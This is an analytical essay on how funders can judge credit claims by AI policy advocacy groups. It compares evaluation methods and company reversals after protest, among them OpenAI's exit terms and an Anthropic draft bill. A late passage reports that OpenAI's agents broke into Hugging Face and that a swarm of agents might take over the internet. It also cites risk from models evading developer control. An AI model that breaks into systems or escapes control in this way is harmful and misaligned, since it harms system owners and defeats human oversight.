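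He replied that he had phrased the list as open questions. But he accepted that a long list of major outcomes, followed by a remark that CeSIA had been present for some of them, gave too flattering an impression of the group. He edited the post to say that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms", and the critic said this resolved most of the worry about attribution.

He also narrowed what he was claiming to four results that he said the public could check, or soon would be able to:

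- amendments to the Hiroshima AI Process questionnaire
- a section on the behaviour of AI systems in a draft report on red lines at UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency
- an interview with the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio by Hugo Travers, a popular French YouTuber
- an opinion poll by the firm OpinionWay

CeSIA helped to produce the last two, and neither is a change in policy. The poll is easy to confirm, because CeSIA's *Seuls 8 % des Français veulent accélérer l’IA* reports that nearly eight in ten French people favoured international agreements to ban AI uses and capabilities that threaten life or fundamental rights. Charbel-Raphael's post says that support for red lines was nine to one, which is consistent with the poll if about nine per cent were opposed and the rest had no opinion. On the UNESCO section, he says that the draft covered how people use AI but not how AI systems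 behave, and that CeSIA wrote the missing part. Publication could confirm that the section exists, but not who wrote it.

### Checking the Hiroshima claim

The amendments are the best of the four to test because the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which runs the questionnaire, has published two versions of it. According to Charbel-Raphael, CeSIA "made sure" the questionnaire included questions on whistleblower protection and thresholds for unreasonable risks.

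OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* includes a threshold question very close to the one he described. It asks how an organisation sets thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", may count as unreasonable. The first version, OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asked companies how they define types of risk, "such as unreasonable risks", but had no question on thresholds.

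The final text has no explicit whistleblower question. The closest is a question on staff training that gives "confidential channels to report concerns" as one example of what a company might describe. CeSIA may have got a fuller question into a draft, and someone may have cut it later, but "made sure" is too strong for what survived. The mismatch makes it slightly more likely that CeSIA took part in the drafting, because someone inventing a role after reading the final text would probably not have picked a question that isn't in it.

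It is harder to say whether CeSIA caused the threshold question, because the question's wording is older than the amendment. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". A footnote to the new question cites those commitments. OECD staff also took material for two other parts of version 2.0 from a later set of voluntary pledges made in New Delhi, and cited those too. They could easily have done the same with the Seoul text without prompting from CeSIA.

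OECD (2026) announced the launch on 28 May and credited a pilot with organisations from seven countries and input from "individual experts". It named none of the experts, so the absence of CeSIA's name means almost nothing. Charbel-Raphael published his post after the launch, when anyone could read the new question, so his accurate description of it is weak evidence too. The public record confirms that the change happened, but it should make an evaluator only a little more confident that the change needed CeSIA.

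### Does private work get corrected?

The critic's remaining objection was that mistakes in invisible work go uncorrected. Nobody criticises a private memo, and if it fails, nobody sees the failure and its author's reputation doesn't suffer. Charbel-Raphael had himself written that perhaps three or four people matter in the executive and that they all know each other. One group's poor advice could therefore make those people unwilling to listen to any other group, and the other groups wouldn't find out why.

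He does get some feedback. He began with what he calls the "bazooka", bringing urgent talking points regardless of what the official needed, and gave it up after finding that it could ruin the relationship. But repeated calls from an official show only that the adviser is useful or agreeable, not that the advice is right. The critic added that trusted advisers feel pressure to avoid unwelcome topics, and so may slow things down. Charbel-Raphael nearly concedes this when he writes that an adviser who never explains the risks may become a sycophant.

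The exchange itself slightly supports the critic. An overstatement in a public post drew an objection and then a correction, but it would probably have gone uncorrected in a letter to a donor.

There is still a good case for confidentiality. Officials ask franker questions of someone who won't quote them, and Charbel-Raphael's account of how advisers earn trust depends on this. Advisers help with whatever the official is working on, and weeks or months later the official calls with a question closer to their real concern. An adviser who published each memo would often not get that call. Officials may also find a measure easier to adopt if no campaign group is celebrating it.

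A group that keeps its work from the public could still give a dated copy of each memo to an outsider bound to secrecy before the decision, and that person could later compare it with the result. A dated message proposing the threshold question, together with the OECD's draft from the day before, would nearly settle who suggested the question first. They still wouldn't show whether the staff would have added it anyway.

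### What makes a claim more credible

A group's claim to credit deserves more weight if the group committed itself to something specific before the outcome. In January 2026, four months before version 2.0 of the framework appeared, *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) recommended that the OECD distinguish AI developers from companies that merely deploy AI, and mix structured questions with open ones. Version 2.0 does both. Because the recommendations came first, they can't have been fitted to the result, and readers can also count the recommendations that weren't adopted. For example, the paper recommended asking whether anyone independent had audited the answers, but version 2.0 has no such question.

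Even so, a date shows only that the proposal came first. Bogen and colleagues report that companies had already told the OECD they were unsure whether to answer as developers or deployers. The OECD therefore had its own reason to separate the two.

Details make a claim of credit more believable because they make a false claim easier to catch. Suppose a group that influenced a change has a 50 per cent chance of naming the clause, the date and the official it wrote to, while a group that had no influence has a 5 per cent chance. The likelihood ratio is then 10, so a claim with those details raises the probability that the group had influence from 20 per cent to 71 per cent. But a group can honestly give all those details even if the official had already decided. If that possibility raises the 5 per cent chance to 20 per cent, the ratio is only 2.5 and the probability of influence rises only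 to 38 per cent.

Admitting failures also makes a source more credible, if the admission goes against the source's interests. In a follow-up essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphael says that he runs a think tank doing the work he recommends, "so discount accordingly". He also says it was a mistake for CeSIA to remove the page about AI risks from its website. These remarks are a reason to trust him somewhat more in general, but they give much less support to his claim, in the same essay, that to his knowledge CeSIA was the first organisation to present on loss of control at three major international institutions. The presentations were private, so only people with inside knowledge could contradict him. A list of every request CeSIA had made, including those that officials rejected, would be more useful than any disclaimer because it would show how often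 the group succeeds.

When an opponent or the decision-maker confirms that a group had influence, the confirmation is valuable if the speaker would rather not give it. For example, the leader of Ghana's delegation credited a campaign's report with correcting his own government's figures. An opponent who raises money by warning of a powerful enemy loses nothing by calling that enemy powerful, and a governor loses very little by thanking allies at a signing ceremony, so their statements are weaker evidence.

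The last check is to compare all the parties' claims. Five groups may all be right that a law would not have passed without them, in which case dividing the credit requires something like the Shapley value. But if each says that it alone wrote the same clause, at most one is right, and an evaluator who knows nothing else should give each claim no more than a one in five chance. A funder who has read only one of the five annual reports won't know to do this.

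## Organising an evaluation: the methods funders use

A funder who reads all five annual reports will see that their claims conflict but still won't know which group to support next year. Asking the groups may not help. Beer and Coffman point out in *Four Tools for Assessing Grantee Contribution to Advocacy Efforts* that advocates work together but compete for the same grants, so they may hesitate to tell a funder how much their allies did. Some foundations therefore hire an evaluator, who needs a method that fits the question, the budget and the date of the funding decision.

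Evaluations often happen too early to answer the question funders most want answered. A two-year grant to an AI policy group, for example, may well end before the bill the group supports gets a vote. Innovation Network, an evaluation firm, warns that proving an effect on a whole population before an ordinary grant ends is difficult or impossible. It suggests assessing strategy, progress and learning instead.

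### Contribution analysis

John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's auditor general, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test with an experiment. He explained it in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis* (2008), a short guide for managers and evaluators. Suppose a foundation gave an AI safety group $300,000 to brief state legislators, who then passed a law requiring companies to report AI incidents. The evaluator would go through six steps:

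1. Set the question. Decide how much certainty the funder needs, list the other likely influences and check whether a programme of this size could plausibly have had such an effect.
2. Write a theory of change, which is an account of how the work was supposed to produce the result. Here, briefings inform legislators, some of them back the bill and it passes. Each link has assumptions (the legislators didn't already know this) and risks (the briefed members may not sit on the right committee).
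3. Gather the existing evidence on the results, the assumptions and the other influences.
4. Write a first account of what the group contributed, and look for its weak links.
5. Collect new evidence on those links, for example through interviews or surveys.
6. Revise the account, and go back to step 4 if it is still weak.

Mayne allows for three levels of effort. At the lowest, the evaluator confirms that the programme did its work and relies on the theory for the rest. That can be enough for vaccination, because earlier programmes have shown that vaccines produce immunity. The middle level adds evidence that the people in direct contact with the programme changed what they did, and the highest follows the effects through to the final outcome. No research on briefings is as solid as the research on vaccines, so an evaluation of an AI policy group that stops at the lowest level shows little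 more than that the meetings took place.

*Tools and Tips for Implementing Contribution Analysis* (Hopkins, 2021) describes using the method in five evaluations of advocacy, which took between six and 18 months with teams of fewer than ten. Hopkins's teams never managed to follow the steps in order. When they asked an audience at an evaluation conference whether anyone had, nobody raised a hand. They rarely had the resources to investigate more than a handful of rival explanations. In Germany, they couldn't interview a key member of parliament because coalition talks lasted throughout their research, so they had to soften some findings.

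Her most useful advice is to start with the outcome and work backwards. In the invented case, the evaluator would ask why the legislature passed the law, then trace the causes back and see whether the briefings were among them. This avoids the bias of tracing one organisation's work forward.

Hopkins says the method aims for a reasonable, evidence-based story, not an objective truth. That is a low standard for a funding decision, since several incompatible stories can be reasonable. She also considers the method unsuitable for questions about return on investment. It may show that the group played a part in the law, but it can't show whether another $300,000 would do more good elsewhere.

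Evaluators have few good models to copy. Kane, Levine and colleagues write in *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work* that the field has lacked rigorous examples of how to study the effect of advocacy on policy. In *Evaluating advocacy*, Naeve, Fischer-Mackey and colleagues (2017) analysed 56 impact evaluations of advocacy. All of them concerned attempts to change how individuals or groups behave, and none examined a campaign to change policy.

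### Harvesting outcomes and interviewing bellwethers

A theory of change is less useful when a group has abandoned its original plan, which happens often in AI policy. For example, a group funded to promote federal licensing may end up improving a whistleblower clause in a state bill. Outcome harvesting suits such cases. As Naeve and colleagues describe it, the evaluator first collects changes from documents and interviews, whether or not anyone planned them. The evaluator then checks each change by comparing sources, and works out whether and how the group contributed. An evaluator who relies on the group's own files may find mostly successes, unless the group also hands over its rejected requests.

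The bellwether method is narrower and tests whether an issue has reached the political agenda. Coffman and Reed, in *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation*, define bellwethers as influential people whose jobs require them to follow many policy issues, such as senior legislators, journalists and business leaders. At least half of those interviewed should have no special connection to the issue. The interviewer tells them only roughly what the conversation will cover and begins by asking which three issues are at the top of the agenda, so anyone who names the issue being evaluated does so unprompted. Later questions ask who its main advocates and opponents are, and how likely the policy is to be adopted within five years.

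The Harvard Family Research Project developed the bellwether method to evaluate a foundation's ten-year programme for universal preschool in California. It interviewed 40 bellwethers in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008, none of whom had received money from the foundation. An interviewer assessing a single AI group would also withhold the group's name to see whether anyone mentioned it.

An increase in mentions of an issue doesn't prove that the campaign caused it. Suppose that in the spring of 2026, 4 of 20 briefed legislators and 3 of 20 unbriefed ones put AI among their top three issues, and that after OpenAI disclosed the break-ins that July, the numbers rose to 14 and 11. Mentions increased by ten in the briefed group and eight in the unbriefed group, so the difference-in-differences estimate of the briefings' effect is only two mentions, which could be due to chance in groups this small.

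### The campaign against the juvenile death penalty

In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court abolished the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. Several foundations had committed more than $2 million to a nine-month campaign to influence the decision, and one of them, the Atlantic Philanthropies, commissioned an evaluation. Patton (2008) describes his methods and conclusion in *Advocacy Impact Evaluation* without naming the case, which Tsui, Hearn and Young (2014) later identified in *Monitoring and evaluation of policy influence and advocacy*.

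Michael Quinn Patton used the general elimination method. The evaluator lists every possible cause of an outcome, works out what conditions each would need in order to have an effect, and rules out those whose conditions were missing. Patton's team interviewed 45 people (56 according to Tsui and colleagues), including the lawyers who argued each side before the Court. They also studied hundreds of documents, among them legal briefs, the Court's opinions, media reports and confidential campaign files.

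Patton considered two main rival explanations. The justices might have decided entirely on the law and their existing views, or other outside influences might have mattered more than the campaign. He judged that the evidence supported neither explanation and concluded that the campaign had "contributed significantly to the Court's decision".

The conclusion may be right, but the evidence can't have eliminated the first rival explanation. The justices deliberate in private, and Patton concedes that until they or their clerks talk, "we are left to speculate". The second rival combines several explanations that needed separate tests. In 2002 the Court had banned the execution of people with intellectual disabilities, which Conner and Williams say jump-started the campaign against the juvenile death penalty. The justices might have extended their reasoning about reduced culpability to juveniles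 without a campaign. The campaign also doesn't explain why the Court had a case to decide. According to HuffPost's *Celebrating the Tenth Anniversary of Roper v. Simmons*, Missouri's supreme court struck down Simmons' death sentence in 2003, and the state's attorney general asked for review.

Outsiders can't check how Patton weighed all this, because his team agreed to circulate the full report only on paper, to the people who had run or funded the campaign. The campaigners had kept a low profile and feared that publicity would rouse opponents. Patton also declined to say which parts of the campaign had worked, because he thought they worked only as a whole. A funder planning the next campaign with half the money would need to know which parts had worked.

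Atlantic may still have been right to pay for the campaign, even if the Court would probably have ruled the same way without it. HuffPost reports that the ruling saved 72 lives. If the campaign raised the chance of the ruling by ten percentage points, it saved about seven lives on average, at roughly $280,000 each. The Court split five to four, so a small influence on one justice could have been enough to change the outcome.

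Patton and Sherwood's *Creating Momentum*, a later evaluation for the same foundation, made a weaker claim about a much larger sum. It found that about $60 million spent between 2004 and 2016 had been "a contributing factor" in the growing momentum to abolish the death penalty. This finding gives a funder little guidance, because it would be surprising if so much money had contributed nothing.

### Choosing a method

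The table includes process tracing for comparison. The last column gives the size of actual evaluations as a rough guide to cost.

| Method | Question it suits | Best time | Scale in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution analysis | Did the group play a part in a known change? | After the outcome | 6–18 months, with a team of under ten |
| Outcome harvesting | What changed, if the original goals no longer apply? | During or after the grant | Depends on how many changes the evaluator checks |
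| Bellwether interviews | Has the issue reached the agenda? | Before the campaign and again later | 40 interviews, then more than 70 |
| General elimination | Which of several explanations survives? | After the outcome | 45 interviews and hundreds of documents |
| Process tracing | Did each step in the explanation happen? | After the outcome | 21 interviews and 50 documents, in Ghana |

Evaluators often combine these methods. Bellwether interviews, for example, can show that an issue rose on the agenda, but evaluators need one of the other methods to explain why.

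### Judging organisations instead of wins

Teles and Schmitt doubt that any formal method can settle such questions. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they describe advocacy evaluation as "a form of trained judgment" and compare a good evaluator to a foreign intelligence analyst. The analyst knows that official statistics have gaps, trusts some informants more than others, and learns even from statements she knows are lies.

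They also distrust the interim goals that funders like to see in plans, because a small early victory can satisfy politicians or mobilise opponents. They would rather funders judged the organisation itself, by whether it can read the politics and change course, whether policymakers take it seriously, and whether it has a plausible plan for protecting what it has won. Even high staff turnover can be a good sign, if the group trains young people whom more prominent organisations then hire. Since nobody knows which strategy will work, they want funders to support many groups and strategies, accept many failures and judge the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible.

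A simple calculation suggests that a funder can learn much more from the combined record of many groups than from a single win. Suppose a strong group wins 20 per cent of its campaigns, while a weak group sees its side win 10 per cent of the time through luck. One win doubles the odds that a group is strong. But if the group wins two campaigns out of ten, as a strong group would on average, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.6. If a funder has ten such groups, and between them they win 20 campaigns out of 100, the odds that it has picked strong groups rather than weak ones rise by a factor of about 85.

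That larger figure assumes that the campaigns succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful in AI policy. The July break-ins may have helped every group that wanted stricter rules, and a federal law overriding state rules could undo all their state victories. Funding ten groups that all depend on the same vote in Congress spreads the risk much less than funding ten independent campaigns would.

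Professional evaluators replied to Teles and Schmitt's essay in May 2011. Devlin-Foltz, who directed an advocacy evaluation programme at the Aspen Institute, agreed that an evaluation can rarely establish exactly who caused a change, but argued that it can still help advocates improve, for instance by showing which of their assumptions was wrong. Coffman and Beer added that the essay had ignored a decade of work on new tools. Teles and Schmitt answered that an evaluator using one of those tools had 43 impacts, activities and interim outcomes to choose from, so was relying on judgement anyway and might as well admit it.

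Schmitt and Teles had softened a little by their 2023 interview in Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Schmitt said evaluators seemed to have absorbed some of the pair's ideas. Teles described the essay as a shield that people could use against unreasonable demands, and said he was not "a complete measurement nihilist". He approves of groups measuring things to improve their own work, but worries that this turns into auditing once donors start looking. He still gives luck a very large role, comparing advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, in which the advocate has to load the bullet but mostly can't control when it comes up.

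Both sides therefore accept that evaluation takes judgement, but the evaluators have the better case in wanting that judgement recorded in a form that others can check. Teles and Schmitt themselves warn that leaders with close personal ties judge each other too generously, and that competitors may be too harsh. Both problems are likely in AI safety, where a few dozen people may know all the relevant groups. Reputation is also an unreliable guide. The Washington "Power 25" list, for example, tracked size more closely than success.

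### What AI safety funders can count

ControlAI and the Center for AI Policy both had plenty of activity to report, but it is much harder to say what either changed.

| Measure | ControlAI | Center for AI Policy | What could also explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians | Held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff | The group had persistent staff, whether or not they persuaded anyone |
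| Interim result | A public list of parliamentarians who support its statement | Three offices accepted its edits to draft bills | The signatories already agreed, or the offices would have made similar changes |
| Outcome sought | A prohibition on superintelligent AI | Federal licensing of advanced AI | An alarming event, or another group's work |

Activity counts are evidence of access, so an evaluator learns more from a low count than from a high one. Media mentions are no better as evidence of influence, and a group can also get them by being controversial.

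Interim results are more useful if the evaluator knows where each person started. If a member who had never mentioned AI signs ControlAI's statement and then asks a minister about it, that is better evidence than the same actions by a member who had been giving speeches on AI for years. Coffman and Reed describe a way to record starting positions. At least three to five advocates rate each policymaker's support for a policy from 1 (no sign of it) to 4 (a well-known champion). They also rate the policymaker's influence and their own confidence in the ratings. ControlAI could rate members before the first meeting, and an outsider could rate them a year later from the public record.

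The closure of the Center for AI Policy gives some idea of how AI safety funders judge advocacy. People familiar with the funding told a former staff member that the group's own failings had counted against it. It had hired too quickly and put some people in the wrong roles. Staff had disagreed about its direction, and two founding team members had left early. Funders were also wary of advocacy that might lock in a bad policy or make AI a partisan issue. If this account is right, they judged the organisation more than its output, much as Teles and Schmitt recommend.

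The same former staff member complains that funders tend to favour groups with immediate, concrete outputs. This group had many of those and closed anyway, so meeting counts can't have been decisive. It is still unclear whether the funders judged well. The former staff member knew of no other advocacy group that had continued this group's work on model legislation for strong federal rules. That suggests the group was hard to replace, although other groups may have thought the work was not worth doing.

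### A plan for a small evaluation

Suppose a foundation supports a group that briefs British members of parliament about a frontier AI bill, and expects a vote within a year. The evaluator should begin with a single question that names the act, the outcome and the dates. For example, did the briefings between January and June change whether the bill passed by December, or whether it required outside audits? The foundation should also write down what it will do with the answer, and it can skip the evaluation if it would renew the grant whatever the answer was.

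Before the vote, the foundation, the group and an outsider should each write down the bill's chance of passing with and without the briefings. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* lists nine conditions for successful advocacy, including a mobilised public and powerful inside champions. The list helped one programme estimate the chances of a campaign on oil shale. If the outsider writes 30 per cent with the briefings and 24 per cent without, and the bill passes, the formula 1 − p/q (here 1 − 24/30) gives a 20 per cent chance that the briefings were needed.

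The foundation can compare the first number with what happened, and after twenty or so forecasts it will have some idea of whose to trust. It can never check the second number this way, because the briefings did take place, so the evaluator still has to look for evidence after the vote.

The evaluator next chooses which rival explanations to test. A small budget probably allows no more than four. Here they might be that ministers already wanted the bill, that an AI incident alarmed members, that a public campaign persuaded them, or that companies asked for the bill to head off something stricter. Before reading the group's files, the evaluator should write down what evidence each explanation would have left behind. The evaluator then reads perhaps fifty documents, including dated briefing notes, drafts of the bill, debates and published records of ministers' meetings.

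The evaluator should hold an hour-long debrief with the group and its allies soon after the vote, to ask what happened in private while people still remember it. Innovation Network devised this kind of debrief in 2006, when leaders of a coalition for immigration reform were too busy for interviews during the most important weeks of their campaign.

An evaluator might interview fifteen people: three from the group and its allies, four members or aides whom the group briefed, three whom it didn't, three officials who worked on the text and two opponents. As in the bellwether method, the interviewer shouldn't tell anyone outside the group and its allies beforehand which group the evaluation concerns. Fifteen people are too few to measure opinion. Even if the evaluator had picked them at random and five credited the briefings, the true share could plausibly be from about 12 to 62 per cent. The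 interviews are better for establishing who knew what, and when. Patton's rule was to stop once further sources add nothing new, but this works only if some of those sources are outside the coalition.

Finally, a reviewer with no ties to the group and no grant from the foundation should read the evidence before seeing the evaluator's conclusion, and write down a separate probability that the briefings were needed. If the evaluator says 50 per cent and the reviewer says 15, the report should give both figures and identify the evidence they disagree about. The group can correct factual errors but shouldn't edit the verdict.

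A full evaluation might take 35 working days. At $600 a day it would cost $21,000, which is 7 per cent of a $300,000 grant but 42 per cent of a $50,000 one. For small grants, a foundation could ask only for the forecasts and the debrief, and pay for full evaluations of only a few. It should choose those few at random, because programme staff would be tempted to pick the grants that seem to have gone well.

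## Judging company reversals after protest or exposure

Company reversals are among the better evidence about influence because a published policy or signed contract records the company's earlier position. The company changes course soon after critics object, and it often gives a reason.

A short interval between exposure and reversal is especially useful evidence. Suppose a company would drop an unpopular contract term for its own reasons about once every two years, so its chance of doing so in any given week is about 1 per cent. If exposure raises that chance to 40 per cent, a reversal in the first week has a likelihood ratio of 40. It would raise the probability that the exposure mattered from, say, 20 per cent to 91 per cent.

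This assumes that the timing of the criticism was unrelated to the company's plans. But journalists often hear about a policy because people inside the company are already arguing over it, and campaigners protest when a contract is due for renewal. If the chance of a change that week was already 10 per cent, the ratio is only 4 and the probability reaches 50 per cent. The company may also have expected to soften the position it put on record, and it chooses the reason it gives with an audience in mind.

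### Four reversals

| | Google and Project Maven | OpenAI's exit terms | OpenAI's nonprofit control | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior position | A Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage | Departing staff who criticised the company could lose shares they had earned | A plan, published in December 2024, to end the nonprofit's control | A confidential text shared with congressional offices |
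| Trigger | Press report, staff letter, resignations | Vox's reporting | Open letters, a lawsuit and two attorneys general | Politico's publication of the text |
| Interval | 12 weeks | 6 days | 4 months | 3 days |
| Stated reason | The backlash (in a staff meeting) | The terms should never have existed | Talks with civic leaders and the attorneys general | Imprecise wording |
| Main rival explanation | The contract was small | A revision was already under way | The attorneys general could have sued | Drafts normally change |
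| Size of the concession | Contract not renewed, plus a pledge on weapons | Most of what critics wanted | Control kept, but profit caps dropped | A promise to reword one part |
| Did it last? | Pledge removed in February 2025 | No known return | Survived the October 2025 restructuring | Too early to tell |

Employee protest very probably caused Google's decision in 2018 not to renew its Project Maven contract. In March of that year the technology site Gizmodo revealed Google's part in the project. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it and around a dozen resigned. On 1 June the head of Google's cloud business, Diane Greene, told staff that Google would not renew the contract. She reportedly said the backlash had been terrible for the company, which executives have good reason to avoid admitting. Days later Google published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract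 was small, but leaked emails showed that Google's sales staff hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, so Google gave up possible revenue by leaving.

Google removed the weapons pledge in February 2025, when its executives cited global competition in AI. The protesters may still have won six years and eight months of restraint at Google, though the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors. Employee sit-ins in April 2024 failed to end Google's cloud contract with Israel, and the company fired about 50 employees afterward. The 2018 protest may therefore have worked partly because of conditions that had changed by 2024, such as how much Google feared losing staff.

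OpenAI reversed itself much faster. On 17 May 2024 Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares, that he had not known about the provision, and that staff had been fixing the paperwork for about a month. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take back shares. On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where it was mutual. If Altman was right about the paperwork, future leavers would have got better terms even without the Vox report. The paperwork changes explain less well why OpenAI also released people who had already signed, within a week of the report.

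The decision on nonprofit control is the hardest of the four to credit to protest. OpenAI announced in May 2025 that its nonprofit would stay in charge, after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. OpenAI could have thanked civic leaders even if they had no influence, but the attorneys general had legal power over the nonprofit and could have gone to court. Campaigners had petitioned both attorneys general, however, so the campaign may have worked through them. If there is a 0.8 chance that the attorneys general were necessary, and a 0.2 chance that they would have accepted the original plan without the campaign, the probability that the campaign was needed by this route is 0.16. The second figure is low because Delaware's review began before the best-known open letter.

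That concession was also smaller than it sounded. Investors' profits had been capped, and anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped the caps, and the nonprofit ended up with about a quarter of the shares.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours, and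 the AI companies could pay them.

Critics focused on three features. The first was how hard it would be to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would also have to weigh how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft did not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a sponsor of SB 53, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

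The second criticism concerned the evaluators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) objected that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The third was preemption, where federal law overrides state law. The draft would have displaced state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including those in the California, New York and Illinois laws. It would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

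Hashim called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July, although he preferred the draft's provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Another critic, Mowshowitz (2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*), judged the draft stronger than the act in some ways and weaker in others.

Anthropic at first defended the text. A spokesperson told Politico that it contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on". By 19 October the company's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, had called the preemption language "not precise enough" and said it would change. Mowshowitz quotes his reply at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), so readers can distinguish what Cimino promised from what he only agreed to discuss.

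| Subject | What Cimino conceded | What he kept or left open |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | New wording, making clearer that states may set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model | Common federal rules on disclosure and incident reporting |
| Blocking a model | The bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power | The need to go to court, and a "meaningful standard" of proof |
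| Size of the risk | It was "probably time to re-evaluate" the thresholds | No new figures |
| Slowing AI development | Nothing | The ideas were too new to put into legal language |

The only firm promise was to revise the preemption wording. The backlash almost certainly explains the timing of that promise, because the company had defended the same text three days earlier and no other known event accounts for the change. The backlash is less certain to be the cause of the revision itself, because Cimino described the text as language for discussion, and congressional offices would probably have asked for changes in private even without the backlash.

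How much Anthropic gave up depends on the starting point. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed a framework and said Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong, and then only in a "surgical" way. Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported the same position at the time. Cimino said the revision would bring the preemption language closer to the June framework. The revision is a concession compared with the October draft, but it mostly restores what the company had said it wanted in June.

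The draft also fell short of the June position on evaluators. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay published with the framework, Amodei had suggested that if private organisations did the testing, the government should authorise and inspect them. Critics were therefore partly asking Anthropic to follow its own published policy, which is easier for a company to concede than a new demand.

Anthropic kept its position on the courts, an issue on which it had a recent grievance. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks earlier that year to comply with export controls. Hashim read the draft as Anthropic's attempt to protect itself from a capricious executive branch. If he is right, Anthropic conceded something when it did because of the backlash, but decided how much to concede based on its own interests.

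According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*, Amodei said on 7 December that congressional offices had asked for language, that his team had gone further than intended and that the preemption wording was too broad. He also said that he had not read the document and that the company's position was unchanged. Like Altman in 2024, he distanced himself from a text his company had produced. His account may be true, but a chief executive would have the same reason to give it if it were false.

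### Did the backlash produce the November proposals?

In November, Amodei went well beyond the leaked draft in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit might mean waiting 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The change does not by itself show that critics shamed him into it.

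A falsifiable version of this claim is that Amodei would not have published proposals this strong by the end of November if safety advocates had ignored the leaked draft. The best evidence against it is how much he had published before the leak.

| November proposal | Earlier public version | What the backlash could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | June framework | Very little |
| Testing and auditing | June framework | Very little |
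| Embedded evaluators | September essay, with an immediate promise by Anthropic | Very little |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | September call for limits on the rate of "unchecked AI progress" | The detail and the timing |
| Pacing the frontier | July employee letter and September essay | The timing |
| Federal law as a floor that states may exceed | June call for "surgical" preemption | Possibly the change in position |

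The July letter, "Pacing the Frontier", shows that the idea was circulating inside the companies nearly three months before the leak. Mowshowitz noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown. Amodei signed it, so the letter is better evidence of what he already thought than of pressure on him.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writing that companies "must slow the pace" at which they improve their models. He proposed embedded evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries and, eventually, a global agreement. He used the letter's phrase and linked to the letter, which shows a connection but not that the letter changed his mind. He gave two reasons: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, as it increasingly helped to build its successors,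 and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the internet.

Those reasons are believable because people at a rival company were reaching similar conclusions. Three days before the essay, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI had also paused parts of its model development after the break-in. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) reports that within hours of Amodei's essay, Altman also promised to admit embedded evaluators. Safety advocates had not yet seen the draft bill.

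Some evidence also suggests that planning began before the summer's incidents. In June Amodei wrote that "more aggressive regulatory measures" might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported this at the time, so he could not have added it afterwards. In October Cimino said that staff were still working out whether the pacing ideas could become policy. This also suggests earlier planning, but it is weaker evidence because he said it while defending the company.

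Commercial interest is another rival explanation. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead might welcome limits that stop others from catching up. But the same motive could explain the leaked draft, which would have made it hard for the government to block a profitable model. Because commercial interest fits the weak bill in October and the strong proposal in November about equally well, it does little to explain the change between them.

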